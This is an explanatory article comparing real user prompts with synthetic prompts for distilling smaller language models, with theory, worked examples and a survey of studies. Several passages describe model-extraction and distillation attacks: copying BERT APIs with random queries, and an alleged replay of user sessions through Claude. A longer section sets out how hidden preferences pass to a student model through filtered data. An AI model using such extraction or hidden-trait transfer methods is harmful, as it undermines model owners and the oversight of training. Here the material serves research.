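# Real user traffic or synthetic prompts for distillation: how much the choice of prompts limits smaller models

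## What distillation is and why the prompts are disputed

Distillation trains an AI model, called the student, on the output of a stronger model, called the teacher. The student is usually smaller, so it answers faster and costs less to run. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, notes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that AI developers routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own large models.

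A distillation run needs prompts, which are the questions or requests that start each exchange. It also needs the teacher's output on those prompts, either written answers or the probabilities behind them, and a training rule that moves the student toward that output. Researchers disagree about where the prompts should come from. Some want requests logged from people using a deployed system, because they think real users bring up situations nobody would think to invent. Others have a strong model write the prompts and expect to lose little or nothing by it.

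According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, Stanford Alpaca, an early public collection from 2023, held 52,000 prompts, and OpenThoughts 3 held 1.2 million two years later. Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train open models, says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part, especially prompts that come with an environment for the model to act in.

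"Distillation" has a narrow sense and a loose one. In the narrow sense, which goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), a student model learns from the teacher model's full set of probabilities. Given a photograph of a BMW, the teacher may assign "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times larger than the one for "carrot", and such ratios show the student which things the teacher treats as similar. In the loose sense, now the common one according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, distillation is any training of a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, usually text obtained through a paid interface. This text contains only the answer the teacher happened to write, without the probabilities of the alternatives.

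### The quantity that distillation minimises

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaPrompts*, write the goal of distillation as an average over prompts:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{D}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

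Here x is a prompt, π_T(· | x) is the teacher's distribution over answers to it, and π_θ(· | x) is the student's, where θ is the set of numbers inside the student that training adjusts. The divergence 𝔻 measures how far apart the two distributions are, and the expectation averages it over prompts drawn from the prompt distribution D.

The trainer chooses D. A request that never occurs in D adds nothing to the loss, and a request that occurs twice as often counts double. A student can therefore match its teacher closely on average over D and still do badly with users if their requests differ from those in D and it fails to generalize to them. Jung and colleagues say that researchers have improved the divergence and the sampling of answers while giving the prompts comparatively little attention.

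The usual divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over next tokens a,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The divergence is the average, over tokens drawn from P, of how much more likely P made them than Q did, on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and swapping P and Q can change it. For example, if the teacher gives "melt" a probability of 0.9 and "remain" 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37 with the teacher as P and about 0.51 with the student as P. The teacher-first version, forward KL, penalises a student for neglecting tokens the teacher favours. Reverse KL penalises a student for favouring tokens the teacher thinks unlikely. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that the two lead to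 different compromises when the student is too limited to copy the teacher exactly.

### Off-policy and on-policy training

A word problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, can illustrate the two main distillation procedures. The answer is zero because the ice melts, although the problem looks like arithmetic.

In off-policy distillation, the student learns from answers the teacher has written. The trainer sends the teacher a question and stores the reply. The student then goes through the reply token by token, predicting each token from the question and the teacher's words so far. Training raises the probability of the token the teacher actually wrote. A trainer with access to the teacher's probabilities can instead have the student match the teacher's whole distribution at each point. Training on text alone has the advantage that it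 works when the teacher's interface returns only text, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores it. In Thinking Machines Lab's example, a student with 4 billion parameters treated the ice-cube question as an arithmetic problem and got it wrong. The teacher, with 235 billion parameters, computed the probability it would have given each token in the student's answer. The heaviest penalties fell on tokens that began the phrases where the student went wrong. The wrong final answer drew no penalty because it was entirely predictable from what the student had written before it. Training then makes the penalised tokens less likely, and the process repeats with a new answer from the student.

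The second procedure is used because a student trained only on teacher answers never trains on its own mistakes. After one early mistake, it is continuing text the teacher would not have produced, and its output moves further from the teacher's. Thinking Machines Lab compares off-policy distillation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into.

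The student learns from states, each consisting of the prompt plus the part of the answer written so far. In off-policy training with stored answers, the prompts and the teacher's replies fix these states in advance. In on-policy training, each new attempt, or rollout, can reach new states from an old prompt. Song and Zheng therefore distinguish between the breadth of the prompts, the depth of the answers, and the renewal that comes from a changing student. A small set of prompts can do well on depth and renewal, but it still fixes where every answer starts, so a student trained only on algebra prompts will not get practice at replying to the fourth message of an argument about a refund.

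### Where prompts come from

User logs are requests that people typed into a deployed system, along with any accompanying material, such as earlier turns, pasted files or complaints about the last answer. Researchers often use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, while companies with products have their own logs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses the Chinese firm Xiaomi of saving sessions from users of its MiMo models and replaying them through Claude to make training data.

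Problem banks are collections of exercises that people compiled, such as competition mathematics. Papers on distillation often call these questions "real", which is true in the sense that no model wrote them. But a competition problem is complete and unambiguous and has one checkable answer, unlike most requests to a chatbot. An experiment that compares generated problems with a problem bank does not test user traffic.

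A model can also write the prompts, starting from seeds, which can be examples, topics, documents or descriptions of a person. Jung and colleagues show the teacher an existing question about a chart, then give it a new chart and ask for a new question. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) gives the generator a few solved examples in a row and stops where the next input should begin, so that the generator writes one. The paper treats the result as noisy, and trains the student on it first and on the original data afterward.

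Hybrid prompts are written by a model working from user logs. The model may clean up or rewrite logged requests, as Anthropic says Xiaomi did when it turned long conversations into tidier exchanges. Or a trainer may fit a generator to the logs and sample new prompts from it. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program did this with WildChat in *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*. They used base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The resulting prompts were hard to tell from the originals and much better than those a chat model wrote on request. Hybrid prompts are synthetic because a model writes them, but their variety comes partly from users, so evidence that they work is poor evidence that a developer can do without logs.

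### The two arguments

The argument for user prompts is that a teacher shows a behaviour only when a prompt elicits it, and users supply prompts that a trainer would miss. Suppose a user asks at the start that nobody touch the configuration file, and three turns later pastes half an error message with the words "still broken". A good teacher remembers the restriction, notices that the message is cut off, and perhaps asks for the rest. A student can learn this from the teacher only if its training contains something similar. A trainer who writes a list of situations, or has a model write one, will leave out some that users would supply. Even a complete list would go out of date, because the prompts a deployed model receives can shift substantially as new tasks and users arrive (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*).

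The second argument concerns testing. If the same model writes the training prompts and the test prompts, both leave out the same things, and the student can pass a test that is a poor measure of how it performs in real use. A post on the blog tianpan.co, *the synthetic training examples whose input distribution did not match* (2026), describes the typical symptom as a high score on the synthetic test with no improvement in the live product's metrics. The post offers a practitioner's reasoning without a controlled comparison, but the logic holds whatever the size of the effect. This problem also takes less to address than the first, since a developer could test on user prompts and still train on synthetic ones.

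Wu and Khatua, in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, spent about a month on synthetic data before they decided to collect real user data. However, they were training models to imitate users, so the models had to learn the human wording, whereas in distillation the user's words are only the input.

The argument for synthetic prompts is older than language models. Liu, Fusi and Mackey (2018), in *Model Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks*, grant that fresh data from the true distribution would be ideal for training a student. But they observe that in distillation the teacher can label any invented input, which would have no label in ordinary learning, so the only limit is the number of queries one can run. In one test, on predicting whether a web page will stay of interest, they compressed 500 decision trees into one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1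 is perfect, the single tree scored 0.856 when it learned from the teacher's own training inputs and 0.882 when it learned from synthetic ones, compared with 0.889 for the teacher. However, the real data in this comparison was reused rather than fresh, and the generator had first learned from real data, which makes the method a hybrid.

Large language models strengthen this argument considerably. A frontier model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including questions, complaints and muddled requests on almost any subject. A trainer can tell it to vary the topic, difficulty and style, and to produce more of whatever is rare. Logs don't offer this control, and may consist largely of requests the student already handles. Synthetic questions are also easy to produce. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) describes generating a new question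 and its answer from one seed with a request to the teacher.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go furthest in this direction in *Ask to Distill*. They argue that a training question only has to lead the student into states where the teacher's predictions differ from the student's in a way the student can learn from. The question need not contain any knowledge or resemble anything a user would ask. They train a generator to write such questions. With one pair of models, students averaged 46.2 on six mathematics benchmarks after training on these questions, and 43.0 after training on a problem bank. This comparison doesn't test the other camp's claim, because neither the training nor the benchmarks involved user requests.

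The two camps disagree about how far a student's improvement on one set of prompts carries over to requests outside that set, though both can accept the formula for the loss.

### What "matters more" could mean

The claim that user prompts matter more is too vague to test. It could refer to any of four faults in a synthetic prompt set, each with its own remedy.

If users do things that no generated prompt contains, making more prompts with the same generator may not help. Someone has to find the missing situations, and logs of real user traffic are the obvious place to look.

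Synthetic prompts may cover the right situations in the wrong proportions. For example, a generator may produce some vague follow-ups but far too few. The trainer can then sample the underrepresented kinds of prompts more often, but this requires knowing the right proportions. A developer could estimate them from logs without training on any logged requests.

Hinton and colleagues showed in an experiment how these two faults can look alike. They removed every handwritten 3 from the images on which the student learned from its teacher. The student then got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test wrong, mostly because one setting, which controls its overall tendency to answer "3", was far too low. After the researchers raised it, the student missed only 14, although it had never seen a 3 in training. The small probabilities the teacher assigned to 3 on images of other digits had conveyed most of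 what a 3 looks like. A student can therefore gain an ability even when its training data leaves out the situations that call for it. The correction worked less well when the training images included only 7s and 8s. The student then erred on 47.3% of the test, and still on 13.2% after a similar correction. The researchers also chose both corrections using results on the test, which included the digits missing from training.

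Generated requests may be longer, tidier and more explicit than what people type. If wording is their only fault, a model might fix it by rewriting them. The difference in wording matters to the extent that the student answers the same request differently when it is badly worded.

A user's message often makes sense only with the earlier turns, the attached file or the failed attempt it refers to, and a generator that writes single questions leaves these out. Better wording does not automatically supply that context. In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, Anthropic Fellows researchers gave their prompt generator to Petri, an automated agent that tests how other models behave, and had a judge model pick the real conversation out of pairs. Petri's opening messages then fooled the judge 47% of the time, up from 23% and close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the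 full transcripts were no more convincing than before.

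## What theory says about a mismatched prompt set

Statisticians call it covariate shift when inputs occur with different frequencies in training and in use, but the right answer to each input stays the same. This happens, for example, when a student model is trained mostly on coding questions but its users mostly ask about recipes.

The assumption that right answers stay the same is shaky in much of machine learning, since house prices and spam change over time, but distillation meets it almost by definition. The teacher's output counts as the right answer, and a fixed teacher has the same distribution over answers to a prompt whether the prompt came from a log or a generator. The prompt has to include everything the answer depends on, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. Otherwise the student learns the right answer to a different question.

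### A bound on the loss in use

Let p(x) be the share of prompt x in training, q(x) its share in use, and ℓ(x) the student's divergence from the teacher on that prompt. Then

$$L_{\text{use}} = \sum_x q(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x) \;\le\; \Big(\max_x \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\Big)\, L_{\text{train}}$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by p(x). The last step replaces every ratio with the largest one, which cannot lower the sum because a divergence is never negative. If vague requests make up 20% of prompts in use and 2% of training prompts, and no other ratio is larger, the loss in use is at most ten times the training loss.

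When a kind of prompt is missing from training, p(x) is zero, the ratio is infinite, and the bound gives no guarantee for those prompts, however low the training loss gets. The student may still do well on them, as Hinton and colleagues' experiment without handwritten 3s showed.

The bound is of little use for language models unless x stands for a type of request, such as coding questions, rather than an exact prompt. Users rarely send a request that matches a training prompt word for word, so with exact prompts nearly every ratio is infinite. When x is a type, ℓ(x) is an average over that type, and the argument works only if the average is the same in training as in use. Much of the disagreement about synthetic prompts is over whether this condition holds. For example, if generated vague requests are easier than the ones people send, a trainer can include exactly the right share of vague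 requests and still underestimate the loss.

The same algebra works for states as well as prompts, which matters for on-policy distillation.

### An example with three types of request

Suppose that 50% of the requests to a chatbot are factual questions, 30% are coding tasks, and 20% are vague requests that call for a clarifying question. Suppose also that training on one type doesn't help the student with the others, and that its error on each type is 1/(1 + n/1000), where n is the number of training prompts of that type. The error is then 1 with no prompts, one half with 1,000, and one tenth with 9,000. These numbers are invented for illustration.

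| Training prompts | Factual / coding / vague | Error on factual | Error on coding | Error on vague | Average error in use | Average error on the training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 10,000 | 50 / 48 / 2 | 0.167 | 0.172 | 0.833 | 0.302 | 0.183 |
| 100,000 | 50 / 48 / 2 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.026 |
| 100,000 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 1.000 | 0.216 | 0.020 |

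With 10,000 prompts in the same proportions as real use, the error in use is 0.225. If a generator writes mostly coding tasks where it should have written vague requests, the error rises to 0.302, because the extra coding prompts help much less than the missing vague ones would have. With 100,000 prompts in these skewed proportions, the error falls to 0.083. Vague requests are still only 2% of the larger set, but that is 2,000 prompts, as many as in the 10,000-prompt set that matched real use.

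With no vague requests in the set, 100,000 prompts give an error of 0.216, hardly better than 10,000 prompts in the true shares. Vague requests account for 0.2 of that error, and adding factual and coding prompts doesn't reduce it. A larger prompt set can make up for under-weighting a type of request only if it includes some requests of that type.

The right-hand column gives the score on a test drawn from the same source as the training prompts. The set without vague requests scores highest of the four by this measure, which illustrates the testing problem described in the case for user prompts.

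Getting the shares exactly right makes little difference here. An even three-way split of 10,000 prompts gives an error of 0.231, so a trainer who knew the three types but not how common each was would lose almost nothing. Not knowing that a type exists increases the error far more, but this is easy to fix once someone notices. If the trainer with 100,000 prompts and no vague ones swapped 1,000 coding prompts for vague requests, the error would fall from 0.216 to 0.116. On these assumptions, user logs are mainly useful for finding out what people ask for, and a fairly small sample might be enough.

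The bound is also very loose here. For the 10,000 prompts with 2% vague requests, the largest ratio is 10 and the training error is 0.183, so the bound is 1.83, even though the error can't exceed 1. The error can reach the bound only if all of the student's training error falls on the prompt type most underrepresented in training.

### Why smaller students depend more on their prompts

In the example, the error on every type could fall to zero given enough prompts, but a small student may lack the capacity for that. The classic analysis is Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which corrects for the mismatch by multiplying each training example's loss by q(x)/p(x), so that training minimises the loss in use. Shimodaira found that with enough data these weights stop mattering if the model can express the true relation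 between inputs and answers, but otherwise they matter however much data there is.

Tian's lecture slides, *Lecture 3* (2024), give a short derivation that also applies to distillation. Suppose some setting θ* of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher exactly. The KL divergence at θ* is then zero, its minimum, on every prompt, so θ* also minimizes the average over prompts, however they are weighted. The same setting is therefore best for both a balanced prompt set and a lopsided one. Tian also shows that in linear regression, the extra error on the shifted inputs shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples.

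Leaving a type of prompt out of training is still a problem for a student with plenty of capacity. If training contains no vague requests, θ* remains a best setting, but other settings may also match the teacher on every training prompt while differing from it on vague requests. Which of these settings the student learns depends on where it started and how it tends to generalise.

Suppose a teacher asks a clarifying question on 90% of vague requests and 10% of clear ones, and the student is too small to tell the two kinds apart, so it has to ask at one rate for both. Forward KL is lowest when that rate equals the teacher's average rate over the training prompts. If 20% of those prompts are vague, the student asks 26% of the time. If 2% are vague, it asks 11.6% of the time, and adding a million more prompts in the same proportions won't change that. Counting each vague prompt ten times and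 each clear one about 0.8 times brings the rate back to 26%. A larger student that can tell the two kinds apart learns the 90% and 10% rates from either mix.

When a student can't match its teacher on every prompt, the share of each kind of prompt in the training set determines where it makes errors. This happens more often with smaller students, so the choice of prompts should matter more for them. The theory gives no size threshold, so one would have to test whether a model with a few billion parameters is too small to detect that a user's message has been cut off.

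Weighting can't help with a type of prompt that is absent, because there is nothing to weight. If 200 vague prompts each count ten times, there are still only 200 of them, and their oddities count ten times as well.

### How far training carried over in older experiments

The three-type example assumes that prompts of one type teach nothing about another, and its result depends mostly on that assumption. Suppose instead that each factual or coding prompt taught the student a hundredth as much about vague requests as a vague request does. The 100,000 prompts with no vague ones would then teach as much about them as 1,000 vague requests, and the error would be about 0.116 instead of 0.216. So even weak carry-over between types removes much of the damage. Several groups measured this carry-over before chatbots existed.

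In *Well-Read Students Learn Better*, Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019) held the number of distillation documents at 1.7 million and changed only their source. The task was to sort Amazon book reviews into three classes by sentiment. The teacher was a version of BERT, a Google language model, with 340 million parameters, and the study's students had between 4 and 110 million. The researchers measured how close each of the four sources was to book reviews by correlating the rankings of the 100 most common words. The correlation was 1.0 for book reviews, 0.76 for film reviews, 0.52 for electronics reviews and 0.43 for Wikipedia paragraphs.

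Accuracy fell along with the correlation. Distillation with Wikipedia paragraphs did 1.8% worse than ordinary training, without a teacher, on 50,000 labelled book reviews. Students lost less if they had first been pre-trained to fill in missing words in general text. After a final round of training on the labelled reviews, these pre-trained students did about 1.5% better than similar students that had skipped distillation, even though distillation had used only the teacher's classifications of encyclopedia text.

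Pre-training also reduced the amount of data needed. Without it, the largest student barely matched the teacher after training on all 8 million available book reviews, and it was 4% behind with 1 million. A pre-trained student one-tenth its size did as well with 5 million.

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) used much less realistic inputs in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*. To test whether an attacker could copy a commercial model without any of its training data, they sent the teacher random strings of words and trained a student on its answers. On judging the sentiment of film-review sentences, the teacher was right 93.1% of the time and the student 90.1%. The gap was larger on harder tasks. On deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the teacher reached 85.8% and the student 76.3%. On SQuAD, where the model finds the answer to a question in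 a passage, the teacher scored 90.6 and the student 79.1 on F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

Using ten times as many nonsense queries raised the SQuAD score to 85.8. Using Wikipedia passages, still with scrambled questions, gave 86.1 with the original number of queries and 89.4 with ten times as many. Realistic passages therefore improved the score about as much as a tenfold increase in queries.

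The queries were only partly random. For SQuAD, the researchers built each question from words in the passage, put a word like "what" in front and added a question mark. The results also depended heavily on using a pre-trained student. A different model trained from scratch scored 79.5 with real SQuAD questions labelled by the teacher, but 55.9 with nonsense and 58.9 with Wikipedia passages. Even the successful students didn't copy the teacher's behaviour closely. On fresh nonsense of the same kind they had trained on, student and teacher agreed at only 50.5 F1. The most likely explanation is that the pre-trained student already had most of the reading ability it needed, and training on nonsense was enough to teach it which task to perform.

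One test by Krishna and colleagues comes close to testing the argument that a teacher shows a behaviour only when a prompt elicits it. They used a newer version of SQuAD, in which the model should recognise that a third of the questions have no answer in the passage. The teacher reasonably marked 97.2% of the random queries as unanswerable. The student therefore learned to recognise unanswerable questions fairly well, scoring 70.9 against the teacher's 78.8, but it scored only 26.6 against 82.1 on answerable ones. The teacher could answer questions, but the prompts rarely elicited answers for the student to learn from. The researchers point out that an attacker could discard most of the unanswerable queries, but only after noticing the imbalance.

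Researchers in computer vision found similar carry-over. In *Knowledge distillation*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) treat distillation as matching two functions, so any image on which teacher and student can be compared is useful, even one with no recognizable subject. They trained on blends of two photographs and showed both models the same distorted image. With only 1,020 training pictures of flowers, a student still caught up with a much larger teacher after a very long training run. A student that learned to classify pets from the teacher's output on pictures of food reached roughly 30% accuracy, compared with about 3% for guessing among the 37 breeds, though pictures of pets worked best. *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?* (2024) later reports successful distillation with unnatural synthetic images from outside the teacher's domain.

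These results are good evidence that training inputs need not resemble the inputs in use, but each task has a narrow set of possible behaviours. A sentiment classifier has to lean toward positive or negative on any input, so even nonsense brings out everything it can do. A chatbot is more like the teacher that can decline to answer, because it has far more behaviours and many of them, like asking for the rest of a truncated message, appear only in particular circumstances.

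### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) describes the most extreme case of carry-over. In its experiments, which Tang, Anand and Paulo summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), a teacher that has been given a preference for some animal writes sequences of numbers. A filter removes any reference to the animal, and a student trains on what remains. The student then tends to prefer the same animal, although nothing in its training was about animals.

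Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen. Suppose teacher and student start with identical parameters θ₀, and the teacher takes one small training step that lowers some loss, changing its parameters by Δ. The student now trains to match the teacher's output on an arbitrary input. To a first approximation their outputs on that input differ by JΔ, where the matrix J records how the output responds to each parameter. A small step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

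$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\,\Delta\big) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. Because the teacher's step followed the negative gradient of its own loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged. The input appears only inside J, so the conclusion holds for digits, poems or random noise. But both models need the same starting point, because otherwise the gap between their outputs mostly reflects unrelated differences, and closing it need not move the student in the direction of Δ.

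*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the one-step argument holds over many training steps. The researchers gave a small network ten outputs for the ten handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning, and trained the teacher only on the ten. The student started from the same initial parameters as the teacher and learned to match the three extra outputs, using only images of random noise. It then recognised real digits with 55.3% accuracy on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing. The updates that improved the match aligned only slightly with those that would improve digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the effect accumulated over training. When the researchers removed this alignment from every update, accuracy fell to 10.1%.

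Unrealistic inputs can even be an advantage for this kind of network. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that random noise brings out more of the teacher's change than structured images do, because the noise varies in every direction.

A smaller student usually can't share its teacher's starting parameters because it doesn't have the same number of them. Most distillation is therefore between different models, and little usually passes between them through number sequences. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences, and two students were trained on them. The student that started as the same Qwen model named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, while a Llama model did so in a few percent. Tang and colleagues compared small models that differed in controlled ways. Among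 students that showed more of the preference than every control student, the median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student had the same base model. It was 0.8 points when they had different starting points and a different order of pre-training data, and 1.9 points when they differed in size. The effect can therefore occur in language models without a shared starting point, but it is much smaller.

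Hadley and Gultepe (2026) suggest in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that the numbers carry the preference through accidental connections inside the network, which another network wouldn't have. To support this, they added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, which created more accidental connections that the two shared. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another.

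Even when teacher and student are identical models, it can matter whether the prompts in use match those in training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, with Qwen's standard instructions at the top of every prompt. In the best run, the student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with those instructions and 12.9% with no instructions, close to the 8.9% before training. LoRA is a low-compute form of training that adjusts a small add-on to the model, and in their tests the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it under full training, in a much smaller model.

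On-policy distillation with the teacher's full probabilities is a partial exception. Tang and colleagues had students continue ordinary text, screened to remove any mention of the preferred animal, while the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In related runs, a few hundred distinct texts gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and then removed animal names from the loss. The student had apparently learned from small changes in the teacher's probabilities for words like "bear" in text about other things, much as Hinton and colleagues' student learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces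 such preferences to a single direction in the teacher's internal activity, and removing that direction while the teacher wrote its data stopped nearly all of the transfer. A general preference like this affects the teacher's probabilities on almost any text, but skills that depend on recognising a particular situation are probably harder to pick up this way.

In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested a case closer to a prompt set that lacks one type of prompt. They trained a network to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing, then made the teacher by training a copy further until it confused trousers with sandals. The student started from the original network and learned only from the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits, so distillation included no clothing. The student picked up about 41% of the confusion when the networks were very narrow,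 and less when they were wider. With each of two convolutional networks, a design made for images, it picked up almost none, even though student and teacher had the same starting point.

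## How real user prompts differ from generated ones

The three-type example used invented proportions. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) measured real ones for a chatbot that answers questions about a university faculty in Warsaw. They gave the faculty's web pages and documents to Google's Gemini Notebook, which, with its default settings, generated 1,851 questions. They also surveyed 89 students, who supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered. Two people who knew the documents well drew up a list of categories from the students' questions, then sorted both sets into those categories.

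| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Concentration over categories (Gini) | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Academic calendar | none | 7.5% |
| Internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Thesis procedures | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| No single page in the collection answers it | 0% | 49% |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every category is equally common and 1 when all questions fall into a single category. The generated questions were spread across the whole collection, while students repeatedly asked about a few practical matters. The generator might produce a full-sentence question about the formalities students have to complete before enrolling for another term, whereas students wrote "Timetable?" or "Session end date?".

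In the notation of the earlier bound, the ratio q/p is about 3.3 for class schedules and infinite for the academic calendar. Running the generator longer would probably not have helped, because a random sample of 165 of its 1,851 questions already covered 93% of the categories in the full set, and further questions mostly added new documents.

The last row of the table is probably the most important for distillation. About half of the students' questions depended on personal circumstances, needed live information or were too ambiguous to match to a page. A good answer to these might be a clarifying question, a referral to a person or an admission that the chatbot doesn't know. Every generated question had an answer in the documents, so a teacher model would rarely need to respond in these ways.

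The chatbot's search component also did much worse on the students' questions than on generated ones. It put the right page among its top five results for 82 to 90% of generated questions, depending on the configuration, and for 53 to 55% of the students' questions that had a right page. Always returning the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions.

The students' questions came from a survey rather than logged traffic, and Kucia and Gawlik note that people may write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot. They also tested a single generator on its default settings. Asking it for short questions, mostly about timetables, would have brought its output closer to what the students wrote, but that would have required knowing that students ask such questions.

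### Length, wording and variety

Search queries show a similar gap in length. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, compared 51 real queries with 31 that models had written for the same public test of search engines. Based on their word counts, real queries averaged about 5.8 words and generated ones about 8.6. They also report that "what" made up 7.1% of the words in real queries and 3.8% in generated ones, and suggest that people ask more direct, fact-seeking questions. But much of that difference arises because the generated queries are longer. "What" appeared about 0.41 times per real query and 0.32 per generated one, and with so few queries, chance could explain the remaining difference.

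Generated prompts are sometimes shorter than real ones. In *RouteNator* (2025), real search queries averaged 7 words, and queries that a model wrote from a single prompt were shorter on average. The difference is large in chat. In *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), user messages averaged 296 tokens, while the model-written prompts of Stanford Alpaca averaged 20. The standard deviations were 1,609 and 15 tokens respectively, so a small number of very long messages raise the average for real users.

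Those messages are presumably so long because people paste things into them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that about two thirds of writing requests are to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user has supplied. To imitate a request to shorten an email, a trainer would have to generate both the instruction and a draft email with the kinds of faults real drafts have.

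Real messages also contain mistakes. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975" and doesn't say what they want to know. Other users switch language in the middle of a message, or move from a question about Chinese slang to the equation of a circle. Ren, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot LLM Synthetic Data with Distribution Matching*, found that text a model writes without examples lacks "imperfect" features like typos and incomplete sentences. For one collection of film reviews, the real text used 13,000 different words, while text generated from a simple prompt used 1,000. A prompt that varied the attributes of each review raised this to 7,200. Reviews aren't requests to an assistant, but generated requests presumably differ from real ones in the same ways.

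It is less clear that real prompts differ from generated ones in variety of subject. *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (2025) compares 10,000 prompts from each of several collections. A model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a collection's score is one minus the average similarity between pairs of embeddings. The real prompts in WildChat scored 0.93, as did the paper's own synthetic set. Another synthetic set, Magpie, scored 0.92, and an older one, Evol Instruct, scored 0.88.

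By this measure, good synthetic prompts are as varied as real ones. But the measure is an average over all pairs of prompts, so rare requests barely affect it. If 2% of prompts are vague follow-ups, they appear in only about 4% of pairs, and removing them would hardly change the score. A synthetic set could match WildChat's 0.93 and still lack every situation used to argue for user prompts.

Real user prompts don't always have more varied wording than synthetic ones. In *From Real to Synthetic* (2025), WildChat has the highest lexical diversity score of 15 collections, at 86.6. LMSYS-Chat-1M, the other large public corpus of user conversations, scores 59.9, below the synthetic Alpaca dataset at 64.1.

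Real users send more unsafe prompts than synthetic sets tend to contain. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat as unsafe, compared with 0.01% of Alpaca's prompts. Commercial models usually avoid writing such material unless a trainer asks for it, and may refuse even then, so a synthetic set that wasn't designed to include it would give the student few examples of how its teacher responds to unsafe prompts.

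### Why generated requests drift

Developers train chat models to give complete, well-organised and unambiguous answers, and the models keep these habits when asked to write as a user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) points out that because typing takes effort, real users write little, leave out details and reveal what they want over several turns.

Several studies have measured the difference by having a model play the customer in a conversation with an AI agent. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 1.0% of the turns GPT-4o wrote as a customer were short, compared with 29.0% of people's turns. GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of turns, compared with 7.3% for people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports words like "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of simulated turns and 19.9% of human ones. Simulated and human turns in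 that study had about the same average length. This doesn't necessarily contradict the first result, because the averages can match even if simulated customers write few very short messages.

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) describes real customers' language as more direct and emotional than that of simulated customers, and often confrontational when a service has failed. In *TRACER* (2026), judges explained why simulated customers seemed non-human. For Gemini and Doubao models, they cited a lack of human imperfection in 93.8 to 98.8% of cases and too much information at once in 78.2 to 87.2%.

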